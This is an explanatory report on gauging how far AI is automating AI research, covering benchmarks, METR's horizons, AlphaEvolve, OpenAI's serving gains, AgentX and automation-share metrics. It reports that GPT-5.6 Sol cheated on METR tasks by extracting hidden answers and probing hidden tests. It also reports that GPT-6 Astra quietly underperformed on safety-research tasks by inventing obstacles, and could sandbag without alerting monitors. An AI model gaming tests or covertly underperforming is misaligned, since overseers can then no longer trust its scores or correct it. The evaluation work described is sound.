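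In the further-training test, an agent has five hours and one H100 to improve a small public model. The agent scores zero if the model doesn't improve, and 100% if the model matches the version its original developers trained to follow instructions. OpenAI found that Sol and Terra could not yet reliably carry out the whole process. They often used the same few strategies whatever the model or goal.

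The index is hard to interpret. Luna scored well below GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests and less than one point above it on the fourth, yet its index is slightly higher. The index therefore probably includes something missing from the list, perhaps the revised MLE-bench, which OpenAI also runs.

The index is also hard to follow over time. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from the same tests. Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, four more than Sol. But OpenAI left the index out of Astra's launch results, so a forecaster who had written a question about it in July would have found no new figure there.

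By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had made "a huge jump" on the NanoGPT test, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that the model met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI had cautioned in the earlier system cards that success on such a small training task does not show that a model could design and run the training of a leading model.

### How much money an agent can use well

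METR tried to measure research ability in a way that better reflects real progress. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. At least one method invented for the contest, the Muon optimiser, is now widely used elsewhere. METR (2026) noted in April that AI agents had set four recent records.

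METR proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value for smaller budgets, but the person is better value for larger ones.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 140 hours and improved the speed by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record, and adjusted the estimates upward because they tended to be too low. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

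It then ran six models on a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could use 32 H100s and cost up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

After $3,300 of spending, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster, the same as a person would have. After $10,000, it had reached only about 1.5%, while a person would have reached about 4%.

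Stopping the agent at $3,300 and starting another would not solve this. METR compares research to picking apples. If agents can reach only the lower branches, the first will already have taken most of the fruit a second could reach. Cheap early gains are therefore poor evidence that agents could keep research going on their own.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' work and would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where the program spent its time. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He rejected some because they were fitted too closely to the test, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target.

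The dollar figures depend heavily on how hard the task is for people. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR therefore trusts comparisons between models more than the dollar amounts.

These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, most likely because people had already done more to improve the speedrun code. The models and code also differed. Early in the speedrun, a 1% gain cost only about $200 of labour, partly because contributors could borrow known methods. The later stage is the better guide to takeoff speed, because leading AI companies have also put years of work into their training code. However, the November jump on OpenAI's version of the task suggests that METR's July figures are already out of date.

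METR's measure also has an endpoint, which an agent would reach if it remained better value than a person at every budget. The two curves would then never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR says that if this were true across all the work at the frontier of AI R&D, that work would count as automated under many definitions.

### The time horizon and its upper limit

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR finds out how long skilled people take on each of a set of software tasks, then has the model try the same tasks to see how its chance of success falls as they get longer. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the model might need only ten minutes.

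Anthropic reports that this figure was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The length of the tasks does not by itself show whether the growth is speeding up.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because METR can't find the point where the model starts to fail. METR (2026) added more tasks in January, but a few months later it could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

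Cheating caused a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

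| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

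METR instead relied on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a reasonable way to judge one model, but it would be a poor way to detect a takeoff, because someone who assumes a model is on trend when the measurement fails could miss a real departure from the trend.

### What the tests leave out

A good benchmark needs a clear goal and a cheap, reliable way to check results, but much of AI research has neither. METR acknowledges that choosing problems with these features could make agents look more useful than they are. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, which was practical because each training run took less than two minutes. Some changes to a leading model can't be tested properly without millions of dollars of computing, and even at $1 million per trial, that many trials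 would cost about $650 million.

The answers may also be in the models' training data. When METR started some agents from an older speedrun record, it found that their training data included later solutions. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they also train their models on the contest itself. Such training would make agents look better than they would on an unfamiliar problem.

The largest omission from these benchmarks is choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at this, but argues that the gap may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if AI never learned to choose good problems, people could concentrate on that while AI did the rest.

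The speedrun contributors' experience partly contradicts this. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and when they found a good one, they could often implement it quickly. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR also estimates that original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Even incremental progress seems to depend on finding new ideas, although AI could take over some of the trial and error.

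### Benchmarks as questions about takeoff speed

Despite these gaps, benchmarks give the earliest warning, and developers can run the same test on each new model. Anthropic's code-speed test showed a large improvement in eleven months, but the effect of that improvement on the company's overall rate of progress is much harder to measure.

Early evidence of research skill is not necessarily evidence of a fast takeoff, though. Consider the question "Will a model solve at least 95% of OpenAI's debugging test by the end of 2027?" Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.95 if takeoff is fast and 0.85 if it is gradual. A yes would raise a forecaster's belief in fast takeoff from 30% to only 32%, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect models to debug well. A no would lower it to 12.5%. A score capped at 100% also stops showing progress near the top, where any acceleration might appear.

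Forecasters could ask a better question using the expenditure horizon, because it has no fixed maximum. They could ask whether agents will take less than a year to go from a $10,000 expenditure horizon to being better value than people at any budget. A short interval would be more likely in a fast takeoff. Seeing one on several research problems would be stronger evidence, since success on a single problem might only mean that developers had trained agents for it.

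However, this milestone could be self-polluting in Newman's sense, because the expenditure horizon will probably be shorter on problems that other agents have already worked on. Forecasters would need problems that people have worked on heavily but agents haven't, and these will become rarer as more researchers use agents.

### When a low score is misleading

For now, benchmarks are more useful for ruling out an imminent takeoff than for confirming one. A model that can't fix ordinary bugs in an experiment probably can't run a research programme by itself. But this reasoning depends on the model trying its best, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes didn't try its best.

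OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. To test this, they prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. They used a hidden marking scheme to measure how much of each task Astra completed. Astra scored about 10% on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions, according to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

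Open refusals explain little of the difference. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded these refusals. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded cases where Astra's written reasoning mentioned a plan to secretly hold back help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful increased the original gap by half.

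OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The company thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, but could not rule out motives that Astra had not written down. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not identify the exact cause.

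The problem appeared when the work looked like safety research, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms on ordinary research benchmarks. But a model could also underperform on a test of dangerous research abilities, and developers might not notice. In separate tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without alerting the monitors. Before treating a low score as evidence against takeoff, evaluators could therefore describe the same task to the model in several ways, as OpenAI did, and check whether its performance changes.

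## AI-written algorithms in a company's own systems

Some of these problems disappear when a company uses AI's work. A company that runs AI-written code in its own data centres has good reason to check that the code works there, and the code addresses a problem the company wanted solved. Forecasters might therefore choose the milestone "an AI system writes an algorithm that a company deploys".

Google had passed this milestone by May 2024, when an AI-written algorithm was already running in its data centres, and no visible takeoff followed. The public learned of it a year later from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced the coding agent of the same name that had written the algorithm. Stricter versions of the milestone could still be informative, but they need to specify who chose the problem, what counts as an algorithm and where the company uses it.

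### How AlphaEvolve works

DeepMind had already built two systems that search for algorithms, both based on AlphaZero. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps. AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of processor instructions and found faster ways to sort small lists. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its sorting code, so AlphaDev arguably passed the milestone before AlphaEvolve did. But for each system, DeepMind's researchers first had to turn one kind of problem into a game it could play.

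AlphaEvolve is more general because it uses language models, which can edit ordinary code. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer starts by supplying instructions, an initial program and an evaluator program that scores each attempt.

Suppose a programmer wants to assign jobs to the computers in a data centre. They might write a simple program that puts each job on the first machine with room for it, and an evaluator that replays last month's jobs and measures how much capacity stays idle. AlphaEvolve then prompts Google's Gemini models to modify the program. The faster model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs and scores every new version. AlphaEvolve adds the best working versions to a database, uses them in its next prompts, and repeats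 the process.

Besides the best program, AlphaEvolve keeps others that differ in ways such as length or complexity, and it can develop several groups of programs separately. This gives an unusual approach time to improve before it has to compete with the leading one. If AlphaEvolve kept only the best program, it could get stuck making small refinements to one idea. One of its searches for faster matrix multiplication needed 15 changes to reach the final version.

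The programmer's part can be harder than it sounds, because writing an evaluator that rewards what the expert wants can be a research project. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve in a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. Important constraints often became clear only after the experts had seen some results.

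### What Google deployed

AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. The rule went into use by May 2024 and recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* puts the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at about $205 billion for AI infrastructure and other projects. Saving 0.7% of that would be worth about $1.4 billion. But it would add the equivalent of less than one machine to every hundred, a tiny gain compared with what Google gets by buying more chips.

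AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it runs on. Training depends on kernels, which are small programs that carry out basic mathematical operations on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made one important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of this kernel cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel took up little of that time. A 23% speedup shortens a program's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an instantaneous kernel would have made training only about 5% shorter.

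If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest, ordinary progress delivers a 1% gain about every four days. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini was real AI self-improvement in the mildest sense, but it was therefore worth less than a week of ordinary progress.

AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit in Google's custom AI chip, the TPU. Google's engineers adopted the change for an upcoming version after checking that the circuit still gave correct answers.

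A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. But the update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would have been the most useful number for judging takeoff speed.

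Other companies now use AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks. That is far more than Gemini's 1%, probably because fewer experts had already spent years optimising Klarna's code. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and a general release followed in July 2026. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists free imitations, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Any company with a suitable problem can now pass the original milestone with an off-the-shelf product.

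### OpenAI's models speed up their own serving

OpenAI reported larger savings in 2026, mostly in serving (running finished models for users). It had been dividing the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could share the chip, but no fixed number suits every mix of requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company's coding agent, Codex, analysed several weeks of real traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work. This increased the speed at which models generate tokens (words and word fragments) by more than 20%.

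Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was continually adjusting the rules for balancing work and had rewritten the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. Its kernel work as a whole cut serving costs by 20%, so OpenAI can generate 25% more output for the same money.

Sol also improved a small "draft" model, which predicts the next few tokens for Sol to check all at once. This takes less time than producing them one by one, and more accurate predictions save more time. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, then started and monitored its training, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

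This is closer to self-improvement than AlphaEvolve's work on Borg, because Sol ran a small research project on part of its own system. The project made Sol cheaper and faster but no more capable. That could speed up AI research indirectly by letting OpenAI run more copies of Sol on the same chips.

### Kuaishou's automated experiments

The Chinese video company Kuaishou automated more of the process, from coming up with ideas to testing them on users. *AgentX* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that improve the recommendations in Kuaishou's app. One agent proposes changes after studying past experiments, another writes the code, and a third runs A/B tests, which show the new version to some users and the old version to others.

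Kuaishou ran three copies of the system, which it calls workers, for three weeks. They came up with 374 ideas, of which 106 passed a review that included human approval. A hundred went on to live tests, and 10 did well enough to launch to everyone. The company compared each worker with an engineer working in the usual way:

| Per worker, per week | AgentX | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
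| Changes good enough to launch | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Increase in time users spend in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas good enough to launch | 2.7% | 5.1% |

AgentX produced nearly 14 times as many launchable changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times the increase in app use, so its average change increased app use by about a quarter as much as an engineer's. Counting launchable changes alone would therefore greatly exaggerate its contribution.

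AgentX also improves itself to some extent. When it finds a recurring mistake in its records, it drafts a change to the instructions that one of its agents follows. It reruns old cases with and without the change, and keeps the change only if the results improve. Between the first week and the third, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, and launchable changes rose from 2 to 5 a week.

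Kuaishou attributes this growth to the system's self-improvement. However, any new system is likely to improve quickly in its first three weeks as people and software adjust to it, and Kuaishou did not run a comparison with self-improvement turned off. The number of successful changes also grew more slowly than the number of experiments. AgentX improved recommendations and its own instructions, but the language models behind its agents stayed the same.

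### Google's research agents

Google says its agents now help develop Gemini. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that in parts of the research process, agents test hypotheses, train small trial models and analyse the results by themselves. They directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and Google plans to increase their share. People still set the goals and decide which ideas to build on, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*.

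This covers much more of AI research than a faster kernel does, but it is harder to use as a milestone because Google has not named a particular algorithm or measured how much the agents saved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped Google develop models faster. In Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also attributes much of the improvement in Gemini 4 to decisions made six or seven months earlier, and says there was no sudden change.

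Google's faster releases are weak evidence for the same reason. It released four Gemini 4 models between September and November 2026, but they belong to one family and probably share much of their development. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick describing Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious initial training run so far. More computing power could therefore explain some of the improvement.

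### What the milestone's wording leaves open

An AI can "write" an algorithm with more or less human direction. With AlphaEvolve, a person chooses the problem and decides how to score the answers, and the AI only searches for a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol did more. OpenAI set the goal of cheaper serving, but the model chose some of the specific problems by finding causes of uneven load that OpenAI's engineers had overlooked. AgentX similarly comes up with its own ideas for reaching a goal set by people.

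AI that depends on people to choose its problems can only work as fast as they supply them. If an engineer needs a month to prepare a problem that AlphaEvolve then solves in two days, making AlphaEvolve ten times faster would barely shorten the project.

"Algorithm" could mean a new method or just a more efficient version of an old one. AlphaEvolve's kernel improvement came from a better way to divide up a calculation that engineers already knew how to do. Its best-known mathematical result was more original, a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But Google DeepMind did not include this among the results it had deployed.

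It would be better for forecasters to require a minimum saving, such as 5% of training time, than a new method, since a saving has the same effect on progress whether or not the method is new. Requiring a new method would exclude the one AlphaEvolve result known to have shortened Gemini's training, but accepting any tuned code would mean including the work of automatic tuning software that existed long before language models.

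"Deploys" is also too broad. It covers Gemini's faster kernel, which directly helps people build better AI, but also a change to Kuaishou's recommendations, which affects which videos people watch and does not directly help AI development. OpenAI's improvements fall in between. More efficient serving can free up chips for research, and faster token generation may speed up reinforcement learning, which uses many generated answers. OpenAI has not said how much either effect has helped its research.

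### Repeated gains and gains that people would have made anyway

The Borg rule saves 0.7% of Google's capacity, but it is a single improvement and would still save about 0.7% after ten years. A takeoff would require many improvements that build on one another.

Suppose a company's AI makes training 20% more efficient in each of three successive years. Efficiency reaches 1.73 times its original level, and progress is fast but steady. If the gains are instead 20%, 10% and 5%, efficiency reaches 1.39 times its original level and progress is slowing, as happens when the easiest savings run out. If the AI delivers each new 20% gain in half the time the last one took, progress is accelerating. A forecaster needs several results measured on the same scale to tell these cases apart.

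OpenAI's reports come close to providing this, but they used different measures. In April the company reported token speed, and in July it reported serving costs and the efficiency of token generation. The reports show that the gains continued after the first success, but not whether they were getting larger or arriving faster. OpenAI expects these improvements to speed up but has not published measurements showing that they have.

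It is also hard to know how much credit to give AI for a change that people would soon have made themselves. Suppose Google's engineers would have found the 1% saving in Gemini's training six weeks later. Having it early would save about ten hours of training in those six weeks, plus the time the engineers would have spent finding it. That is useful to Google but almost irrelevant to takeoff speed.

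AI-written changes can matter to forecasters even when people could have made them. If AI finds hundreds of such changes in days instead of months, research could speed up a great deal. AI may also find efficiency gains that people rarely look for. For example, AlphaEvolve made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models rely on, up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to automatic tools.

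A company could estimate how much AI adds by giving engineers the same starting code and budget the AI had, without showing them its answer. METR's comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun is similar. Companies have little commercial reason to pay people to solve a problem AI has already solved, but they could do it for a random sample of important changes.

### Stricter versions of the milestone

The original milestone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it says little about takeoff speed. Forecasters can make it more informative by adding conditions:

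| Version of the milestone | What the new condition adds | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes an algorithm that a company deploys | The code works outside a test | Met by May 2024 |
| The algorithm makes it measurably cheaper to train the company's next leading model | AI contributes to its own development | Met by May 2025 |
| AI also finds the problem and plans the experiments, while people set a broad goal and approve the result | Progress depends less on human researchers | Partly met in 2026 |
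| AI-written changes at least double algorithmic efficiency within a year | The gains are large enough to affect overall progress | Not shown |
| The improved AI finds further improvements faster than the old AI did on the same budget | AI gets better at improving AI | Not shown |

Letting AI choose its own problems makes the third version stronger evidence, but it also makes cheating more likely if the AI can influence its score. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history of self-improving AI, describes an early example in EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1981 that could write and modify its own rules. EURISKO gave each rule credit for useful discoveries, and one rule earned a nearly perfect score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. A company should therefore keep the final test outside the AI's control, as Kuaishou partly does by measuring how real users respond.

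Doubling algorithmic efficiency in a year would be a much bigger gain than any of the savings described here. At the recent rate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold in a year, so a doubling from AI-written changes alone would equal about three-quarters of a normal year's progress. But total progress might not increase, because AI could be replacing work that people used to do. Forecasters would also have to check whether overall progress had sped up, and companies would have to record who proposed each change and how much it helped.

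The last version is the closest to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. Huxiu calls this step "ignition" and says there is not enough public evidence that any system has reached it. The article describes AIDE², an automated research system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The improvements carried over to tasks it had not seen, but the experiment did not establish that the later versions were better at producing the next improvement.

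Researchers could directly test whether an AI system has become better at making improvements by giving its original and improved versions the same computing budget and asking each to improve a fresh copy of the same system. Kuaishou could run a similar test by comparing AgentX's original and latest instructions, using the same language model and a new set of recommendation problems. If the latest instructions produced more valuable changes, that would be much better evidence of this kind of improvement than growth during AgentX's first three weeks.

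## The share of AI research done by AI

The automation share is the fraction of AI R&D work that AI systems do. A single deployed algorithm does not show a company's overall share. The value also depends on the unit used to count work.

A company could truthfully publish very different figures for the share of its research that AI does, depending on what it measures. Suppose a researcher spends an hour choosing an experiment and checking its result, and an agent spends nine hours writing and running all the code. AI wrote 100% of the code and worked 90% of the hours. If the researcher's time costs $150 an hour and the agent's work costs $50 in total, AI accounted for 25% of the spending. It made none of the decisions about what to study.

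### Lines of code

Companies usually report the share of code written by AI, and code is the easiest unit to count. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

The AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. A minority of teams were near 90%. Redwood thought the company-wide share was also closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as scripts run once and thrown away.

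By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code. Some people had already stopped writing code themselves. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had written none for more than two months.

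The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024. Claude's code can have replaced at most that 2024 amount, so at least about five-sixths of it is extra. An 80% share therefore doesn't mean that AI has taken over 80% of the work people did in 2024.

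Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Redwood points out that AI also makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises AI's share much faster than it raises useful output. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

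The share of code written by AI was a reasonable measure of coding agent adoption in 2025. It is now too close to 100% to show much more, and a rise from 80% to 95% would be about as likely in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one.

### Hours, spending and human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

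eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent workdays per human workday means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person works. The total includes agents running in parallel and agents started by other agents. It doesn't mean that AI did 3.1 days of human work, because it counts time rather than output. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds a full workday to the total, and one that finishes a person's daily work in ten minutes adds one forty-eighth of a workday.

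Agents did about 76% of the work by hours (3.1 parts out of 4.1). Their share of spending was lower for OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, who used more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run finished models). At METR's estimate of $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so agents would account for about a third of the combined cost. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who used more than $7,000 a day, they would account for about 85%.

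Both percentages are probably too high. OpenAI valued the inference at the prices it charges customers, which presumably exceed its costs, and many of its researchers probably earn more than $150 an hour. OpenAI also counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and people who build infrastructure.

The most useful number in OpenAI's report is the share of agents' successful tasks in which a person had to intervene. Unlike running time and spending, it measures how much agents still depend on people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. An intervention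 could be a one-line correction or a complete change of approach, so it would help to know how much human time each one took.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by task to see which parts of research they were doing. It used a list of tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its entries are too broad to distinguish between parts of AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is, in effect, solving problems that involve hardware and software.

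Epoch AI divided AI research into six stages:

- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training, tests, hardware and finished models.
- **Analyse** experiments, models and other people's work.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

The stages contain more than 60 tasks. The "Run" stage, for example, includes watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It divided tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, especially finely because people disagree most about those.

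In January 2026, OpenAI's agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August they were using more tokens on every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. Consistent with this, researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen.

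High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. It might remain so even if AI made every strategic decision, because choosing between two projects may take only a paragraph, while carrying out either one could take millions of tokens. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that AI doesn't make every strategic decision.

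### How much of the work AI leads

Epoch AI also rated how far AI had automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
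| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February and 26% by August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4. None of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

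Part of the seemingly sudden rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months may come from how the measure works. Suppose 90% of the work was already at level 3 in February, and 26 of those 90 percentage points moved up to level 4 by August. The average level of that work would have risen only from 3 to about 3.3. If many tasks were just below level 4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all up at about the same time. The same could happen between levels 4 and 5, so companies should publish the share of work at every level.

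The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Choosing which model to train next might take a few people an afternoon and determine how a company uses most of its computing power for months. That decision counts for almost nothing if tasks are weighted by working time, but it could outweigh all the coding if they are weighted by the resources they control.

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and says its list will need revision. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems may not need to write memos for one another, and new ones may appear. Suppose AI leads 45 of 60 tasks, or 75%, and research then requires 20 new tasks that only people can do. AI still leads 75% of the original list but only 56% of the new one. The first figure shows how far AI has advanced, and the second shows how much the company still depends on people. A growing gap between them would support the possibility,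 which Toner and colleagues describe, that automation keeps creating new work for human researchers.

### Signs in how a company runs its research

A company's budgets, staffing and rules can also show how much it relies on AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose six measures of this kind:

| Measure | What would suggest more automation | What else could cause it | Who could collect it |
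|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time coding and running experiments, more time directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Companies, using software that outside groups could build |
| Number of researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the most and least productive | Funding, the job market or a change of strategy | Companies; outsiders could estimate numbers from sites such as LinkedIn |
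| Use of computing power | A larger share for the company's own AI agents | More efficient models, customer demand or pressure from investors | Companies; outsiders could make rough estimates from spending |
| Capital share of spending | Computing takes up more of the R&D budget | Larger training runs, chip prices or waste | Companies, from their accounts; governments, through confidential reports |
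| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Leaders adopt AI's recommendations with little change | Staff may misjudge AI's part or play it down | Companies, through a survey at each major decision; governments, confidentially |
| Permission lists | AI may take major actions, such as starting a large training run, without approval | The written rules may differ from practice | Companies |

The capital share is easy to calculate, but it is ambiguous on its own. A company that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 80%. Spending another $5 billion on larger training runs would raise the share to 87%, even if AI did no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how the computing power is used. More computing for internal agents would suggest automation, especially if it grew faster than the computing used to serve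 customers. If both grew at the same rate, the company might simply be getting bigger.

The number of researchers can mislead in the opposite direction. Until AI can do everything, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, which gives companies a reason to hire. Staff numbers could therefore stay level or rise until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching which roles companies hire for. A company that lays off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists may expect AI to take over engineering first. But if automation comes quickly, AI could replace people in the research before hiring changes.

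Records of how researchers spend their time would measure this share more directly. An AI program could classify what is on each researcher's screen. A large shift from work such as writing code to work such as reviewing an agent's output would be strong evidence of automation. However, the program would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and many employees would object to being monitored.

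Permission lists and surveys of major decisions come closest to measuring who controls the research. A survey could record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation that leaders adopted. A permission list would show what AI is allowed to do without human approval, but it would understate AI's control if people approve requests without properly checking them.

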